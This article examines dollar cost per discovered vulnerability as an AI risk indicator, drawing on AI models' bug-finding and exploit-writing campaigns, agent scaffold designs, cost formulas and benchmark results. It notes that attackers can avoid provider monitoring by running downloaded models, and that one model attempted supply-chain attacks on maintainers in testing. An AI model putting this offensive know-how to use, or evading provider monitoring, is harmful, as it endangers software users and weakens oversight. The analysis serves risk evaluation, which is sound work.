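# Dollar cost per discovered vulnerability as an indicator of AI risk

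## What does it mean to discover a vulnerability, and who pays for it?

A software vulnerability is a flaw in a program that someone could use to break its security, for instance to read private data or take control of a machine. People have searched for such flaws by hand and with automatic tools for decades. AI models can now do much of this work, and the people who test them usually report the ability as a success rate, the share of attempts in which a model completes a task. An alternative measure, the dollar cost per discovered vulnerability, divides the cost of a search by the number of vulnerabilities found. Its supporters want to track it over time as a sign of how much danger AI adds. But "discovering a vulnerability" covers several kinds of work, which different people do at very different prices.

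### One flaw, from suspicion to patch

Suppose a few volunteers maintain a free library for reading image files, and thousands of programs rely on it, including a popular web browser. Many real libraries resemble this one. For one rare combination of image dimensions, the library reserves too little memory and writes past the end of it. The mistake has been in the code for twelve years.

Discovery starts when someone reading the code, or a tool or model scanning it, flags the arithmetic as wrong. The result is only a candidate report, an unchecked claim that a vulnerability may exist. Producing a plausible one used to take an expert's time. Now anyone with access to a model can do it, and the burden of checking the report falls on whoever receives it. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* describes how, only months earlier, prompting a model to find a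 "problem" cost almost nothing, while responding to the resulting report was slow and expensive.

A reviewer then has to reproduce the fault, judge how serious it is and make sure that nobody has already reported it. If the claim holds up, it becomes a validated finding, a confirmed vulnerability that is real and distinct from the others. The scarce resource is competent reviewers' time. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, publishes running totals for its own search of open-source software. By 2 November 2026, its models had produced 37,966 candidates. Six outside security firms engaged by Anthropic had reviewed 6,376 of these and confirmed 6,009, or 94 percent. Five in six candidates had had no such review, and Anthropic describes human review as the step that limits the pace. The confirmation rate may be lower for the remaining candidates, because Anthropic sends the most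 serious-looking ones to reviewers first. The confirmed total also includes real bugs that later turn out to be duplicates.

The best evidence in a report is a proof of concept, an input or program that triggers the flaw. In the example, this would be a small image file that crashes the library. Whoever reports the flaw usually supplies the file, so proof and validation often happen together. For memory-handling errors, a standard checking tool can be nearly enough to confirm the flaw. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic sent Mozilla 112 Firefox bugs found by an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, and that all of them were real. A faulty login check causes no crash, so confirming it takes a person who knows how the program should behave, and that knowledge is harder to get than a crash log.

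Turning a crash into a break-in takes more work. The attacker needs an exploit, a working program that uses a vulnerability to gain access or control. Specialists have long written exploits, and their skill is rarer than a code reviewer's. Some real flaws may never yield an exploit. Carlini and colleagues describe a 16-year-old vulnerability in FFmpeg, a widely used video library, that they think would be hard to exploit. A model that finds flaws well may still be unable to exploit them reliably. Opus 4.6 turned vulnerabilities it had found in Firefox's JavaScript engine into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. When the researchers repeated the experiment with the newer Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave to selected partners in April 2026, they got 181 working exploits.

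Even a working exploit may not get an attacker far. A modern browser handles each web page inside a sandbox, a closed compartment with few permissions, so an attacker who takes over the image library controls little outside that sandbox. Getting out takes an exploit chain, which combines several exploits to get past successive layers of protection. Mozilla explains that a single serious bug is usually not enough to compromise Firefox, and that real attackers have to chain several. The scarce item is a complete chain whose exploits all work reliably against the same version of the same product. Small expert teams build these chains, and governments are the main customers.

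Defenders can stop much earlier. Mozilla's engineers generally rate a bug by the symptoms of the crash, assume that a determined attacker could use it, and fix it without building an exploit. Maintainers are responsible for the fix, or patch. They have to understand the flaw, change the code without breaking anything else, test the change and release it, and they are short of time. Firefox shipped 423 security fixes in April 2026, against 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025, and more than 100 people contributed code to the effort. The volunteers who maintain an image library don't have that many people. Of the 5,087 vulnerabilities that Anthropic had reported to open-source projects by early November, it knew of patches for 629, or about one in eight. That share should rise, since patches take time.

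A vulnerability is a zero-day until the software's maintainers learn of it. After disclosure or a patch, it becomes an N-day, which is publicly known but still present on every machine that has not updated. The time between a fix becoming public and users installing it is the patch gap. N-days are usually easier to exploit because the announcement and the patch both point to the flaw. *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (Markovic, 2026) reports an analysis by Google's threat researchers, who suggest that N-days account for most of the growth in exploitation during 2026. In one case, an AI research agent found a flaw in a remote-access product, and attackers were using it within four days of its public disclosure. But the researchers saw attackers exploit only about one in 431 of the vulnerabilities disclosed in 2026.

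### Who pays for the search

A software owner can pay for the search directly, with staff or computing time. Much of the computing time goes on fuzzing, which means feeding a program huge numbers of generated inputs and watching for failures. Many modern fuzzers also track which parts of the program each input reaches, and build new inputs from those that reach new parts. Fuzzing scales well, but *No, Your Tools Are Not Enough* (Bajaj, Shoshitaishvili and colleagues, 2026) points out that it can miss whole paths through a program. The FFmpeg flaw went undetected through years of fuzzing.

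An owner can instead offer a bug bounty, a reward to outsiders who report vulnerabilities. The owner pays only for results, and outsiders bear the cost of searches that find nothing. Google's bounty programmes paid out more than $17 million in 2025, according to *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro, 2026).

Exploit brokers buy exclusive exploits and resell them, mostly to governments. They advertise prices in the millions of dollars for a way into a current phone. The buyer pays for secrecy and reliability as well as the flaw, and the exploit keeps its value only while the flaw stays unpatched. Pesoli and colleagues therefore insist on separating the price of an outcome from the cost of producing it.

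When AI is used, whoever buys the model's time also pays for discovery. In Anthropic's programme, the company pays for the model and engages the outside reviewers, while maintainers put in working hours that may go unpaid. Pesoli and colleagues expect candidate vulnerabilities to become cheap, and the main shortage to become the labour needed to validate them, review patches and get releases out. Anthropic's totals fit that account well, but they describe one company's programme. A company with its own engineers can clear its queue much faster, as Mozilla did.

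### How an AI agent searches code

An AI agent is a model that plans, acts through tools and adjusts to the results. The scaffold is the software around the model that supplies the tools, splits up the work and checks the results. Bajaj and colleagues divide a typical search into five phases. The agent studies the target and how its parts fit together, then narrows the search to the most likely kinds and locations of flaws. It forms hypotheses about particular flaws and tests them by running the program or by handing the claim to another agent. Flaws that pass the tests go on to a report, a patch or further analysis. In their experience, agents do better with this sequence than with a single request to find a vulnerability, and testing against the running program removes many false reports.

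Carlini and colleagues used a simple scaffold for Mythos Preview. They put the program and its source code in a container, an isolated environment with no internet connection. The model first ranks every file from 1 to 5 by how likely it is to hold an interesting bug. A file that only defines constants gets a 1, and one that handles data from the internet may get a 5. The scaffold then works down the ranking, starting many copies of the agent and giving each a different file so that they do not all find the same bug. Each copy reads the code for possible bugs, runs the program to test them, and either submits a report with a proof of concept or reports that it found nothing. A fresh agent then checks whether each reported bug is real and worth attention. Human reviewers see the most serious of the remaining bugs.

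Mozilla built something similar on top of its fuzzing system, with parallel jobs that each took one target file. Besides searching for bugs, its engineers had to remove duplicates, track and rank the bugs, and ship the fixes, all in ways that suited Firefox's code and working habits. A team can reuse a scaffold on another project more easily than it can reuse the processes for these other steps.

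The bill for the model depends on tokens, the units of text, each roughly a short word, in which AI companies price its use. Input tokens (what the model reads) and output tokens (what it writes) have separate prices. Pesoli and colleagues put the cost of generating candidates in one line:

cost = runs × (input tokens per run × input price + output tokens per run × output price) + tools

"Tools" means storage and the computers that build and run the target program. The listed prices for Claude Opus 4.6 are $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens. A hypothetical run that reads two million tokens and writes 100,000 would cost $10 plus $2.50, or $12.50, and a thousand such runs would cost $12,500 before tools. A thousand is realistic, since Carlini and colleagues made about that many runs against OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Runs that find nothing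 still cost money, and nobody knows beforehand which will succeed, so it makes most sense to count costs for a whole campaign, a set of runs against one target or group of targets. The line also leaves out reviewers' wages, which can change the total a good deal.

Searches like these have become routine. Epoch AI's *Cyber vulnerabilities*, a dataset built on the public CVE catalogue of disclosed vulnerabilities, has 17,223 new entries for November 2026, against 3,009 for November 2025. In *100.000 CVEs*, Cornelißen (2026) reports that Josh Bressers of the security company VulnCheck attributes "a majority of what we're seeing" to AI search. That is an expert's estimate, since the catalogue has no standard label for AI discoveries. Anthropic has a programme that gives selected partners its strongest model, but VulnCheck credits it with only 442 of the year's entries, about half a percent. Cornelißen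 instead attributes most of the rise to the many researchers and companies that now search code with AI tools.

### What a risk indicator is for

Several companies that build the most capable models publish safety frameworks, such as Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). These set out in advance which abilities would be dangerous and how the company will respond as a model approaches them. To act on such a plan, a company needs something to measure. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) uses the term key risk indicator for a proxy that a developer uses to monitor risk, and ties levels of the indicator to safeguards that the developer must then have in place. Developers use a proxy because the harm itself would come too late to serve as a warning.

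Governments and a few well-funded groups could find zero-days and build exploit chains long before AI. The change to watch for is more people gaining these abilities. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, by Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025), argues that expense kept most others out. Finding a single zero-day could take an expert months. If AI does part of that work, the cost falls and more attackers can afford it. The paper identifies this fall in cost as the primary cyber risk from advanced AI. It proposes tracking the cost with a "basket of cyber goods", a set of typical attack patterns whose cost evaluators would measure again as models improve. Statisticians track inflation in a similar way.

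Safety frameworks have been less exact. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes Anthropic's concern about the ability to "significantly enhance or automate sophisticated destructive cyber attacks", and objects that most of the company's thresholds were not numerical. It also asks that indicators correspond to tests the company actually runs. Either a success rate or a dollar figure would satisfy both demands. Even Rodriguez and colleagues, who argue for measuring cost, gave their headline result as the number of tasks solved, with Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash completing 11 of 50.

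Evaluators therefore have to choose whether to look for the warning in how often models succeed or in how much a success costs. *When Success Rates Mislead*, an article by Irregular, a company that tests AI models, calls the second measure expected cost per success. It is the cost of all attempts, including failed ones, divided by the number of successes. Which measure shows sooner and more reliably that people who could not find and exploit vulnerabilities before can do so now?

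## Why measure cost instead of success rate?

A model that succeeds once in a hundred attempts sounds harmless. But if an attempt costs $1, someone who keeps trying can expect to pay about $100 for a success, and plenty of criminals can afford that. Irregular proposes expected cost per success for this reason, as an addition to the success rate rather than a replacement for it. Its article gives two results for an advanced model that had to reach a set goal in a practice attack:

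| Challenge | Success rate | Average cost of a run | Average cost of a successful run | Expected cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploiting a misused cryptographic scheme | 1.7% | $3.81 | $2.87 | $224 |
| Moving through a network and exploiting an N-day | 4.16% | $40.18 | $7.15 | $965 |

The network challenge was over four times as expensive as the cryptography challenge, even though its higher success rate makes it look easier: the model solved it more than twice as often. Part of the cost gap comes from Irregular's limits, which stopped runs after 100 steps on the cryptography challenge and after 1,000 on the network challenge. A successful run ends when the model reaches the goal, while a failing run can continue to the limit, so failures account for most of the cost. An attacker has to pay for those failures too, so the $2.87 for successful runs alone is no guide to an attacker's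 budget. Irregular argues that evaluators should treat a challenge as practically solved once a success costs this little.

### What a rare success costs

Suppose each run costs *c* dollars on average and succeeds with probability *p*, regardless of earlier runs. The first success then takes 1/*p* runs on average, so its mean cost is *c*/*p*. For the cryptography challenge, this is $3.81 divided by 0.017, or $224.

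However, a budget equal to the mean cost is often too small. The chance that *n* runs all fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. An attacker with $224 can pay for about 59 runs of the cryptography challenge, with a 36 percent chance that all of them fail. Cutting that chance to 5 percent takes about 3/*p* runs, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. A 95 percent chance of success therefore needs a budget of about 3*c*/*p*, which is about $670 for the cryptography challenge and $2,900 for the network challenge. But half of all attackers would solve the cryptography challenge within 41 runs, for about $155.

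The same reasoning gives a lower bound on cost when every run fails. If *n* runs all fail, the 95 percent upper bound on the success probability *p* is about 3/*n*, because any higher probability would have made that outcome less than 5 percent likely. A tester who spent *S* dollars in total paid *S*/*n* per run. Dividing that by 3/*n* gives *S*/3, so the test supports only the claim that a success costs at least about a third of what the tester spent. The test sets no upper limit on that cost, since *p* may be zero.

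Irregular asks evaluators to report how much they spent on an unsolved task, and contrasts a task still unsolved after $10,000 of attempts with one abandoned after $2. By the formula, a success costs at least about $3,300 in the first case and at least 67 cents in the second, which is too low a bound to be reassuring.

Estimates based on very few successes are also unreliable. Irregular's 4.16 percent success rate in the network challenge is almost exactly what one success in 24 runs would give. If the sample was that small, the 95 percent confidence interval for the true success rate would run from about 0.1 to 21 percent. At $40.18 a run, the cost per success could then be anything from $190 to $38,000. Reports that publish a cost per success should therefore also give the number of successes.

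### When another attempt is not a fresh chance

The formula assumes that every run has the same chance of success. Real runs often don't, because a model can repeat the same mistake and some targets are much harder than others. Anthropic's *Building AI for cyber defenders* (2025) contains enough data to check this assumption. It describes tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on CyberGym, a benchmark built from real open-source programs with known vulnerabilities. With one attempt and at most $2 per program, the model found a new vulnerability in 5 percent of cases. With 30 attempts and no $2 limit, it found one in just over 33 percent of projects.

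If every attempt had an independent 5 percent chance of success, thirty attempts would have succeeded on about 79 percent of programs. The model also had to reproduce known vulnerabilities from a description. It did this for 28.9 percent of programs in one attempt and 66.7 percent in thirty. If the attempts had been independent and equally likely to succeed on every program, thirty would have been enough for nearly all of them. The spending cap can't explain the shortfall, because it was removed for the thirty-attempt runs, which should have improved their results. Some programs must have been much harder for this model than others, and perhaps impossible.

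An average over targets of varying difficulty can be wrong for every one of them. Imagine ten targets and runs that cost $1 each. The model cracks one target half the time and can never crack the other nine. The overall success rate is 5 percent, so the expected cost per success is $20. An attacker who picks a target at random for every run will pay that much on average. But an attacker who needs the weak target will pay an average of $2, and one who needs any of the others will never succeed, however much they spend.

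CyberGym allows a rough version of this calculation. One attempt per program costs at most $2 and finds a new vulnerability 5 percent of the time, so finding a program with a new vulnerability costs at most $40. Anthropic puts the cost of thirty attempts on one program at about $45. Thirty attempts succeed for 33 percent of programs, which works out to roughly $135 for each program in which the model finds something. An attacker who will take any vulnerability would therefore do better to try each program briefly and move on. An attacker who needs a way into one particular program has about a one-in-three chance for $45, with no reliable estimate of the cost if those attempts fail. These figures cover only the cost of running the model, not the cost of validating what it finds.

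On a live network, a failed attempt can also change the target, for example by crashing a service or locking an account. *The “Bubble” of Risk*, from Princeton's technology policy centre (CITP), reports that the risk from an agent depends significantly on whether the effects of its earlier actions persist. Failed attempts matter much less when searching a downloaded copy of a program, because the attacker can restore the copy after every run.

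### How much should the model be allowed to spend?

The evaluator sets much of *c* in the formula by deciding when to stop a run, so *c* is not just a property of the task. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, examined this choice with Irregular in its March 2026 publication *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*. AISI let models use up to 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. Both summarised older parts of a run so that the model could keep working after its memory filled up.

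Each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. About 8 percent of AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Even at the highest limit, the average run cost around $10 and the most expensive less than $60. Irregular's average cost per run ranged from under $1 on easy challenges to nearly $100 on a few of the hardest.

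AISI expected the cost per success to fall and then rise as the budget grows, and the measured curves did so. Almost no runs succeed on a very small budget, and a very large one mostly prolongs runs that have already gone wrong. If failing runs use their whole budget, doubling it lowers the cost per success only when the success rate more than doubles. In AISI's example, a model succeeds 5 percent of the time at 2 million tokens and might reach 30 percent at 50 million. The budget grows 25-fold and the success rate sixfold, so the cost per success would roughly quadruple.

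Long runs can still be the better choice for attackers, because the additional successes may come from tasks that short runs never solve. AISI's test The Last Ones simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that no model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens. A thousand runs of 2 million tokens each would cost far more than one long run and still not complete the attack. The token budget with the lowest cost per success has to be found separately for each kind of task, because pooling easy and hard tasks hides it.

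A fixed budget distorts success rates too, and the distortion grows as models improve. AISI found that the tokens needed for a task increase with the time it would take a skilled person, from thousands of tokens for a one-minute task to millions for a one-hour task. A cap therefore cuts off the longest tasks first. In AISI's tests, the best models could complete tasks of about two hours with 80 percent reliability when given 2.5 million tokens, and tasks of about 14 hours when given 50 million. The trend in task length over the past year was also about 60 percent steeper with the larger budget, so an evaluator with the smaller one would have underestimated both the danger and how fast it was growing.

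In another account of its tests, AISI reports that without the cap of 2.5 million tokens, success rates are so high that it cannot calculate this task length. Once a model reaches a success rate of 100 percent, that measure can't show further improvement, but the model's cost per success can still fall by a factor of ten or a hundred. This may be the strongest technical reason to measure cost when following the trend over several years.

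More money doesn't always help, though. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen et al., 2026) tested ten models on 71 capture-the-flag tasks, which are security puzzles where the solver must break in and retrieve hidden text. All ten were still improving at 50 million tokens. On The Last Ones, with a limit of 100 million tokens, three of five models were still improving. Sonnet 4.5, the oldest, had stopped at a low level, apparently because it lacked the ability to go further, and Claude Mythos Preview, the newest, had levelled off near the top.

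McFadyen and colleagues also separated three kinds of progress that a single cost figure combines. Newer models can solve tasks that older ones never solved, solve familiar tasks more often, or use fewer tokens per solution. On the security puzzles, all three improved from one generation to the next. In the other subjects tested, such as mathematics and programming, models gained new abilities more consistently than they reduced token use. A task that no earlier model could solve has no earlier cost to compare with, so its first solution can't appear as a fall in cost, but it does appear as a rise in the success rate from zero.

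The software in these tests reported whether an attempt at a security task had succeeded, which favours the models because it showed when to continue. An attacker trying to break into a system gets similar feedback, because the break-in either works or fails, but someone looking for unknown flaws in source code often lacks such a clear signal.

### Models at equal cost, in attack and defence

Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026), in *Beyond Success Rate*, compared models under a fixed spending limit, usually $2.10 per attempt. Their offensive test was Cybench, a set of 39 capture-the-flag challenges from professional competitions, which each model attempted three times. Their published cost per solve divides the bill for all three rounds by the average number of challenges solved in one round. This must be so, because the bill for Claude Opus 4.8, $94.58, would exceed the cap if it covered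 only 39 attempts. Expected cost per success, as Irregular defines it, is therefore about a third of the published figure. The last column of the table gives it:

| Model | Limit per attempt | Success rate | Refusals in 117 attempts | Published cost per solve | Expected cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | $2.10 | 94.1% | 7 | $1.16 | $0.39 |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | $2.10 | 86.4% | 0 | $1.45 | $0.48 |
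| DeepSeek v4 Flash | $0.80 | 76.1% | 0 | $1.03 | $0.34 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $2.10 | 76.2% | 5 | $3.18 | $1.06 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $2.10 | 9.4% | 106 | $0.42 | $0.14 |
| Claude Fable 5 | $2.10 | 0% | 117 | none | none |

Opus 4.8 and the cheaper run of DeepSeek v4 Flash had almost the same success rate, but a success with Opus cost three times as much. Someone who saw only the success rates would have missed that DeepSeek, an open-weight model that anyone can download and run, cost less per success.

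The table also shows a weakness of the cost measure. GPT-5.6 Sol looks like the cheapest model even though it refused nine attempts in ten, because refusals add almost nothing to the bill. When Kassianik and colleagues repeated the test after OpenAI had verified their account, Sol solved 87.2 percent. They caution that other things may have changed between the runs. Still, neither the 9.4 percent nor the 14 cents was a good guide to what the model could do for a user it did not refuse. Fable 5 refused every attempt, so its score of zero is not evidence that it lacks ability.

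The average can also hide how much each additional success costs. The two DeepSeek rows come from the same runs, which the researchers replayed with a lower spending limit. Raising the limit from $0.80 to $2.10 produced about 12 more successes and added $18.45 to the total cost. That is roughly $1.50 per additional success, compared with an average of $0.34 per success at the lower limit. An attacker who needs one of the harder targets faces the higher cost.

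Kassianik and colleagues tested defence with 31 questions about two simulated attacks on a company, one that defaced its website and one that used ransomware. The models had to search the company's security logs and could pay for outside information, such as the ownership history of a web address. Opus 4.8 earned 93.9 percent of the available points with 603 tool calls, while DeepSeek v4 Flash earned 73.0 percent with 4,450. Doubling DeepSeek's spending limit to $4.20 raised its score to 73.9 percent, a difference small enough to be noise.

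The researchers conclude that attack and defence scale differently. In the offensive challenges, more money lets the model explore further and recover from false starts. In an investigation, the extra money often goes to more searches after the model has already overlooked the crucial evidence. Their results support this for only some models. Spending beyond $0.80 per attempt raised Opus 4.8's score by 18.8 percentage points in attack and 2.6 in defence. GPT-5.5 showed the opposite pattern, gaining 2.6 points in attack, where it had little left to gain, and 6.9 in defence.

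Another problem is that the defensive questions have been public for years. Opus 4.8 scored 50.0 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 54.9 percent when they saw only the questions, without the logs. A larger budget doesn't help a model that has memorized the answer, so memorization could explain some of the flatness. Reading logs after an attack is also a different job from searching code for flaws, and a defender who searches code may well benefit from extra spending in the same way as an attacker.

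### Which attackers can afford to fail?

Irregular limits its proposal to attackers whose main obstacle is money, such as a ransomware gang that will take any vulnerable company. These attackers have many possible targets, can try again after a failure, and face little risk of punishment. Defenders have to pick out the serious attempts from a mass of failed attacks and ordinary traffic. A dollar figure also makes it easier to set a warning level for this kind of attacker. A cost of $1,000 per success can be compared with what a small criminal group can spend, whereas it is unclear whether a success rate of 5 percent should cause alarm.

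For a government agency that wants access to one ministry's network, the success rate matters far more than cost. The agency has plenty of money, and a failed attempt may alert the defenders and close the route for good. In a simple model, each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, defenders notice each failure with probability *d*, and the operation ends when they do. The chance of getting in before then is *p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*d*). With the 1.7 percent success rate of Irregular's cryptography challenge and a 10 percent risk of detection per failure, that chance is only about 15 percent, however much money the agency has. With a 50 percent success rate, it is 91 percent.

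OpenAI makes a related point in its *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the document that describes its tests of GPT-5.2. For a test on flaws in web applications, OpenAI counted only whether the model succeeded on a single attempt. It wanted to know how consistently the model succeeds, partly because defenders look for attackers who make many attempts.

This objection is much weaker for discovering vulnerabilities than for break-ins. Anyone can download an open-source library and search it a thousand times without its maintainers noticing. The company that supplies the model may notice, because it can monitor how the model is used. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* describes extensive monitoring for malicious coding and action against accounts. An attacker can avoid this monitoring by running a downloaded model on their own machines. So the case for measuring cost is stronger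 while the attacker is looking for a flaw, and the case for measuring success rate is stronger once the attacker has to use it against a guarded system.

Irregular accepts that a task no model has solved still marks a real boundary, whatever the cost. It treats a step from zero to 1 percent as the likely crossing of a capability threshold, though the change may seem minor to people who look only at success rates. This interpretation is justified only if testers spent enough before recording zero successes. If they spent little, slightly more spending could have produced a success. Zero successes after heavy spending is decent evidence of a limit, at least for that model with that scaffold and budget.

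Another objection is that dollars are an unstable unit. Suppliers change their prices, usually downwards, so a published cost can soon be too high. Irregular suggests repeating tests regularly or printing token counts beside the dollar figures. Costs also depend on the scaffold. A skilled group may build a better one than the evaluators did, and a beginner may be unable to reproduce theirs. *Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025)*, a page from an academic leaderboard for AI agents, reports that on CORE-Bench, a test unrelated to security, the model scored 62 percent for $68 with one scaffold and 33 percent for $85 with another. Irregular recommends a safety margin for attackers who are more efficient than the testers. Success rates depend on the scaffold too, but price changes affect only the dollar figure.

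### Who publishes cost figures?

Irregular's article says system cards usually leave out cost and names only two exceptions, neither of which gives everything Irregular's measure requires. Anthropic's card for Sonnet 4.5 reports an average cost on CyberGym of $1.53 per attempt in the thirty-attempt test, and $0.81 per successful attempt. The $0.81 leaves out the money spent on failed attempts, so it understates the cost of getting a success. If each attempt succeeded about 28.9 percent of the time, the model's success rate under the $2 cap, the expected cost of reproducing one vulnerability would be a little over $5.

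According to the same card, Anthropic's models became less likely over several generations to find a flaw other than the one described in their instructions. Anthropic attributes the decline to better models finding the described flaw instead. A cost calculated from counts of new vulnerabilities could therefore have risen while the models were becoming more capable.

OpenAI published cost per success for GPT-5.2, using tests by Irregular and assuming the same prices as for GPT-5. The average was $10.80 for finding and exploiting vulnerabilities (83 percent success rate), $3.70 for simulated network attacks (100 percent) and $12.90 for avoiding detection (73 percent). But these averages include only challenges that the model solved at least once, so they omit the money spent on challenges it never solved.

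Leaving out unsolved challenges can make progress look like a setback. Suppose a model solves nine challenges at $5 each, and its successor also solves a tenth, for $200. The average cost per success rises from $5 to $24.50, even though the new model still solves the first nine for $5 each. To avoid this, evaluators would have to track the cost of each challenge separately and report the minimum cost, *S*/3, for unsolved ones.

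Irregular's *Testing AI Agents on Web Security Challenges* applies the measure to individual tasks. The models solved nine of ten challenges, and the article gives an approximate expected cost per success for each of the nine.

Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that OpenAI's model, one of the strongest of late 2026, solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and devices, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. With both models' tokens priced the same, its successful runs were also "substantially less expensive" than Sol's, so the saving must come from how the models used tokens. But the article gives no dollar figure and again leaves out the cost of failed runs.

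On a separate set of long attack scenarios, GPT-6 Astra's average success rate was 59 percent, compared with 27 percent for Sol. If the cost per run stayed the same, that difference alone would cut the expected cost per success roughly in half. Irregular's *Offense at Scale* identifies two ways attacks can become cheaper, fewer steps per attempt and a higher success rate, and Astra seems to show both.

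Time is another substitute for a price. *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, from the software security company Socket, reports OpenAI's expert-led tests in hours. Astra took 29 hours to build an exploit chain for a browser, and another 12 to adapt it to the official release, which had protections that the first version lacked. It is hard to estimate cost from hours without also knowing how many copies of the model were running and how many tokens they used.

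Neither GPT-6 Astra nor GPT-5.6 Sol solved any of the challenges that Irregular rates as "Elite", its hardest category. By Irregular's own standard, the article should include how much was spent on these attempts, but it doesn't. The models may have failed because solving an Elite challenge costs at least tens of thousands of dollars, or only because the testers stopped early.

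## What counts as a finding, and what counts as its cost?

In a practice challenge, the evaluator defines success beforehand and a program counts the successes. In a search of real code, whoever reports the results decides what to call a finding and which spending to include, and those decisions can change the cost per finding more than a hundredfold.

### One flaw in OpenBSD, at three prices

Carlini and colleagues ran Claude Mythos Preview about a thousand times on OpenBSD. The worst flaw it found lets an attacker crash any OpenBSD machine that responds to ordinary internet connections. The run that found it cost less than $50. All the runs together cost less than $20,000 and produced several dozen more findings.

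The $50 figure makes sense only in hindsight, as Carlini and colleagues point out, because nobody could have known beforehand which run would succeed and paid for only that one. An average run cost at most $20. If one run in a thousand finds this flaw, the expected cost of finding it is up to $20,000. With only one success, the 95 percent confidence interval for the chance per run goes from about one in 40,000 to one in 180. At $20 a run, the expected cost could be anywhere from $3,600 to $790,000.

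This calculation also treats the runs as interchangeable, but they concentrated on different files, so most had little chance of finding this flaw. Someone who already knew the right file might find the flaw again for about $50. Pesoli and colleagues warn against using such repeats to estimate what discovery costs, because a tester who knows the flaw's location skips most of the search.

Charging the full $20,000 to one flaw is also misleading, because it treats the dozens of other findings as free. Pesoli and colleagues instead divide the total by the number of findings. Each finding cost at most $833 if "several dozen" means 24, or at most $417 if it means 48. But Carlini and colleagues don't specify how many findings were duplicates or unrelated to security, and excluding those would raise the cost per vulnerability.

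Even a single flaw can be hard to count. The OpenBSD crash depends on two mistakes. One is a missing check on the start of a range of data, which is normally harmless. The other is a write to an invalid memory address, at a point in the program that normal traffic can't reach. The missing check lets an attacker reach it. A programmer might record these as two bugs, although together they give an attacker only one vulnerability.

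### Five costs behind one finding

The $20,000 also leaves out the people who check what the model reports. Pesoli and colleagues divide the full cost of a campaign into five parts:

- generation (*G*), the cost of running the model and its tools
- validation (*V*), which covers reproducing the reported flaws and removing duplicates
- impact (*I*), the work of showing what an attacker could do with a flaw
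- remediation (*R*), the preparation of patches, tests and explanations
- triage (*T*), the time that the software's maintainers spend on ranking reports, reviewing patches and releasing fixes.

Different results require different parts of this work. Suppose a campaign produces *N* candidate reports, a share *s* of them turn out to be vulnerabilities, and a share *e* of those are exploitable. Then:

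cost per validated finding = (*G* + *V*) / (*N* × *s*)

cost per exploitable finding = (*G* + *V* + *I*) / (*N* × *s* × *e*)

cost per accepted finding = (*G* + *V* + *R* + *T*) / (*N* × *s*)

The validation cost grows with the number of candidates. If a reviewer needs *h* hours for each report and costs *w* dollars an hour, *V* is *N* × *h* × *w*, and the first formula becomes:

cost per validated finding = *G* / (*N* × *s*) + (*h* × *w*) / *s*

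The price of the model appears only in the first term. Even if the model were free, a validated finding would still cost (*h* × *w*) / *s*. If a reviewer costs $150 an hour and spends an hour on each report, and one report in five describes a real vulnerability, that is $750. At that hourly rate, only faster checking or more accurate reports would reduce it.

A tool with a low cost per candidate can therefore have a high cost per validated finding. If one tool produces 1,000 candidates for $1,000 and another produces 100 for $2,000, the first costs $1 per candidate and the second $20. If each batch contains 50 real vulnerabilities and each candidate takes an hour to check at $150 an hour, a validated finding costs $3,020 with the first tool and $340 with the second. Pesoli and colleagues raise this possibility for downloadable models, which may save on generation but cost more overall if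 their reports are less accurate.

Their formula for accepted findings divides by the number of confirmed vulnerabilities, so it understates the cost unless maintainers accept all of them. In Anthropic's open-source programme, about one in eight reported vulnerabilities had a known patch by early November, so the cost per patched vulnerability was about eight times the cost per reported one.

Attackers don't pay for remediation or triage. Of the three measures, the cost per exploitable finding is closest to what they spend, so it is the most useful for judging risk. However, calculating it requires a value for *e*, which the published accounts of the OpenBSD and Firefox searches don't provide.

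### What did the Firefox vulnerabilities cost?

Early in 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 searched Firefox for two weeks. According to Anthropic, the model scanned nearly 6,000 C++ files, and the company sent Mozilla 112 distinct reports. Mozilla's *Hardening Firefox with Anthropic’s Red Team* counts 22 vulnerabilities among them, 14 of high severity. That is about five reports for each vulnerability and eight for each high-severity one.

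Anthropic did not publish the cost of this search, so Pesoli and colleagues worked through an example with assumed costs. They supposed that the model cost between $5,000 and $20,000. For validation, they assumed half an hour to two hours per report, by experts who cost $100 to $250 an hour, which adds between $5,600 and $56,000. The cost of a "finding" then depends on what one counts:

| What counts as a finding | Number | Model cost only | Model and validation |
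|---|---|---|---|
| Any report | 112 | $45–$179 | $95–$679 |
| A vulnerability | 22 | $227–$909 | $482–$3,455 |
| A high-severity vulnerability | 14 | $357–$1,429 | $757–$5,429 |

The total is roughly $480 to $3,450 per vulnerability. Pesoli and colleagues present their figures as a sensitivity check rather than a measurement. By these figures, checking could easily cost as much as searching, or several times more.

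Anthropic says that identifying vulnerabilities was "an order of magnitude cheaper" than exploiting them, and its exploit attempts had cost about $2,000 per success. Taken literally, this means the search cost about $200 per vulnerability, or $4,400 for all 22. If Anthropic meant $200 for each of its 112 reports, the total would be about $22,400. One total is just below the assumed range and the other is just above it, so the range seems reasonable.

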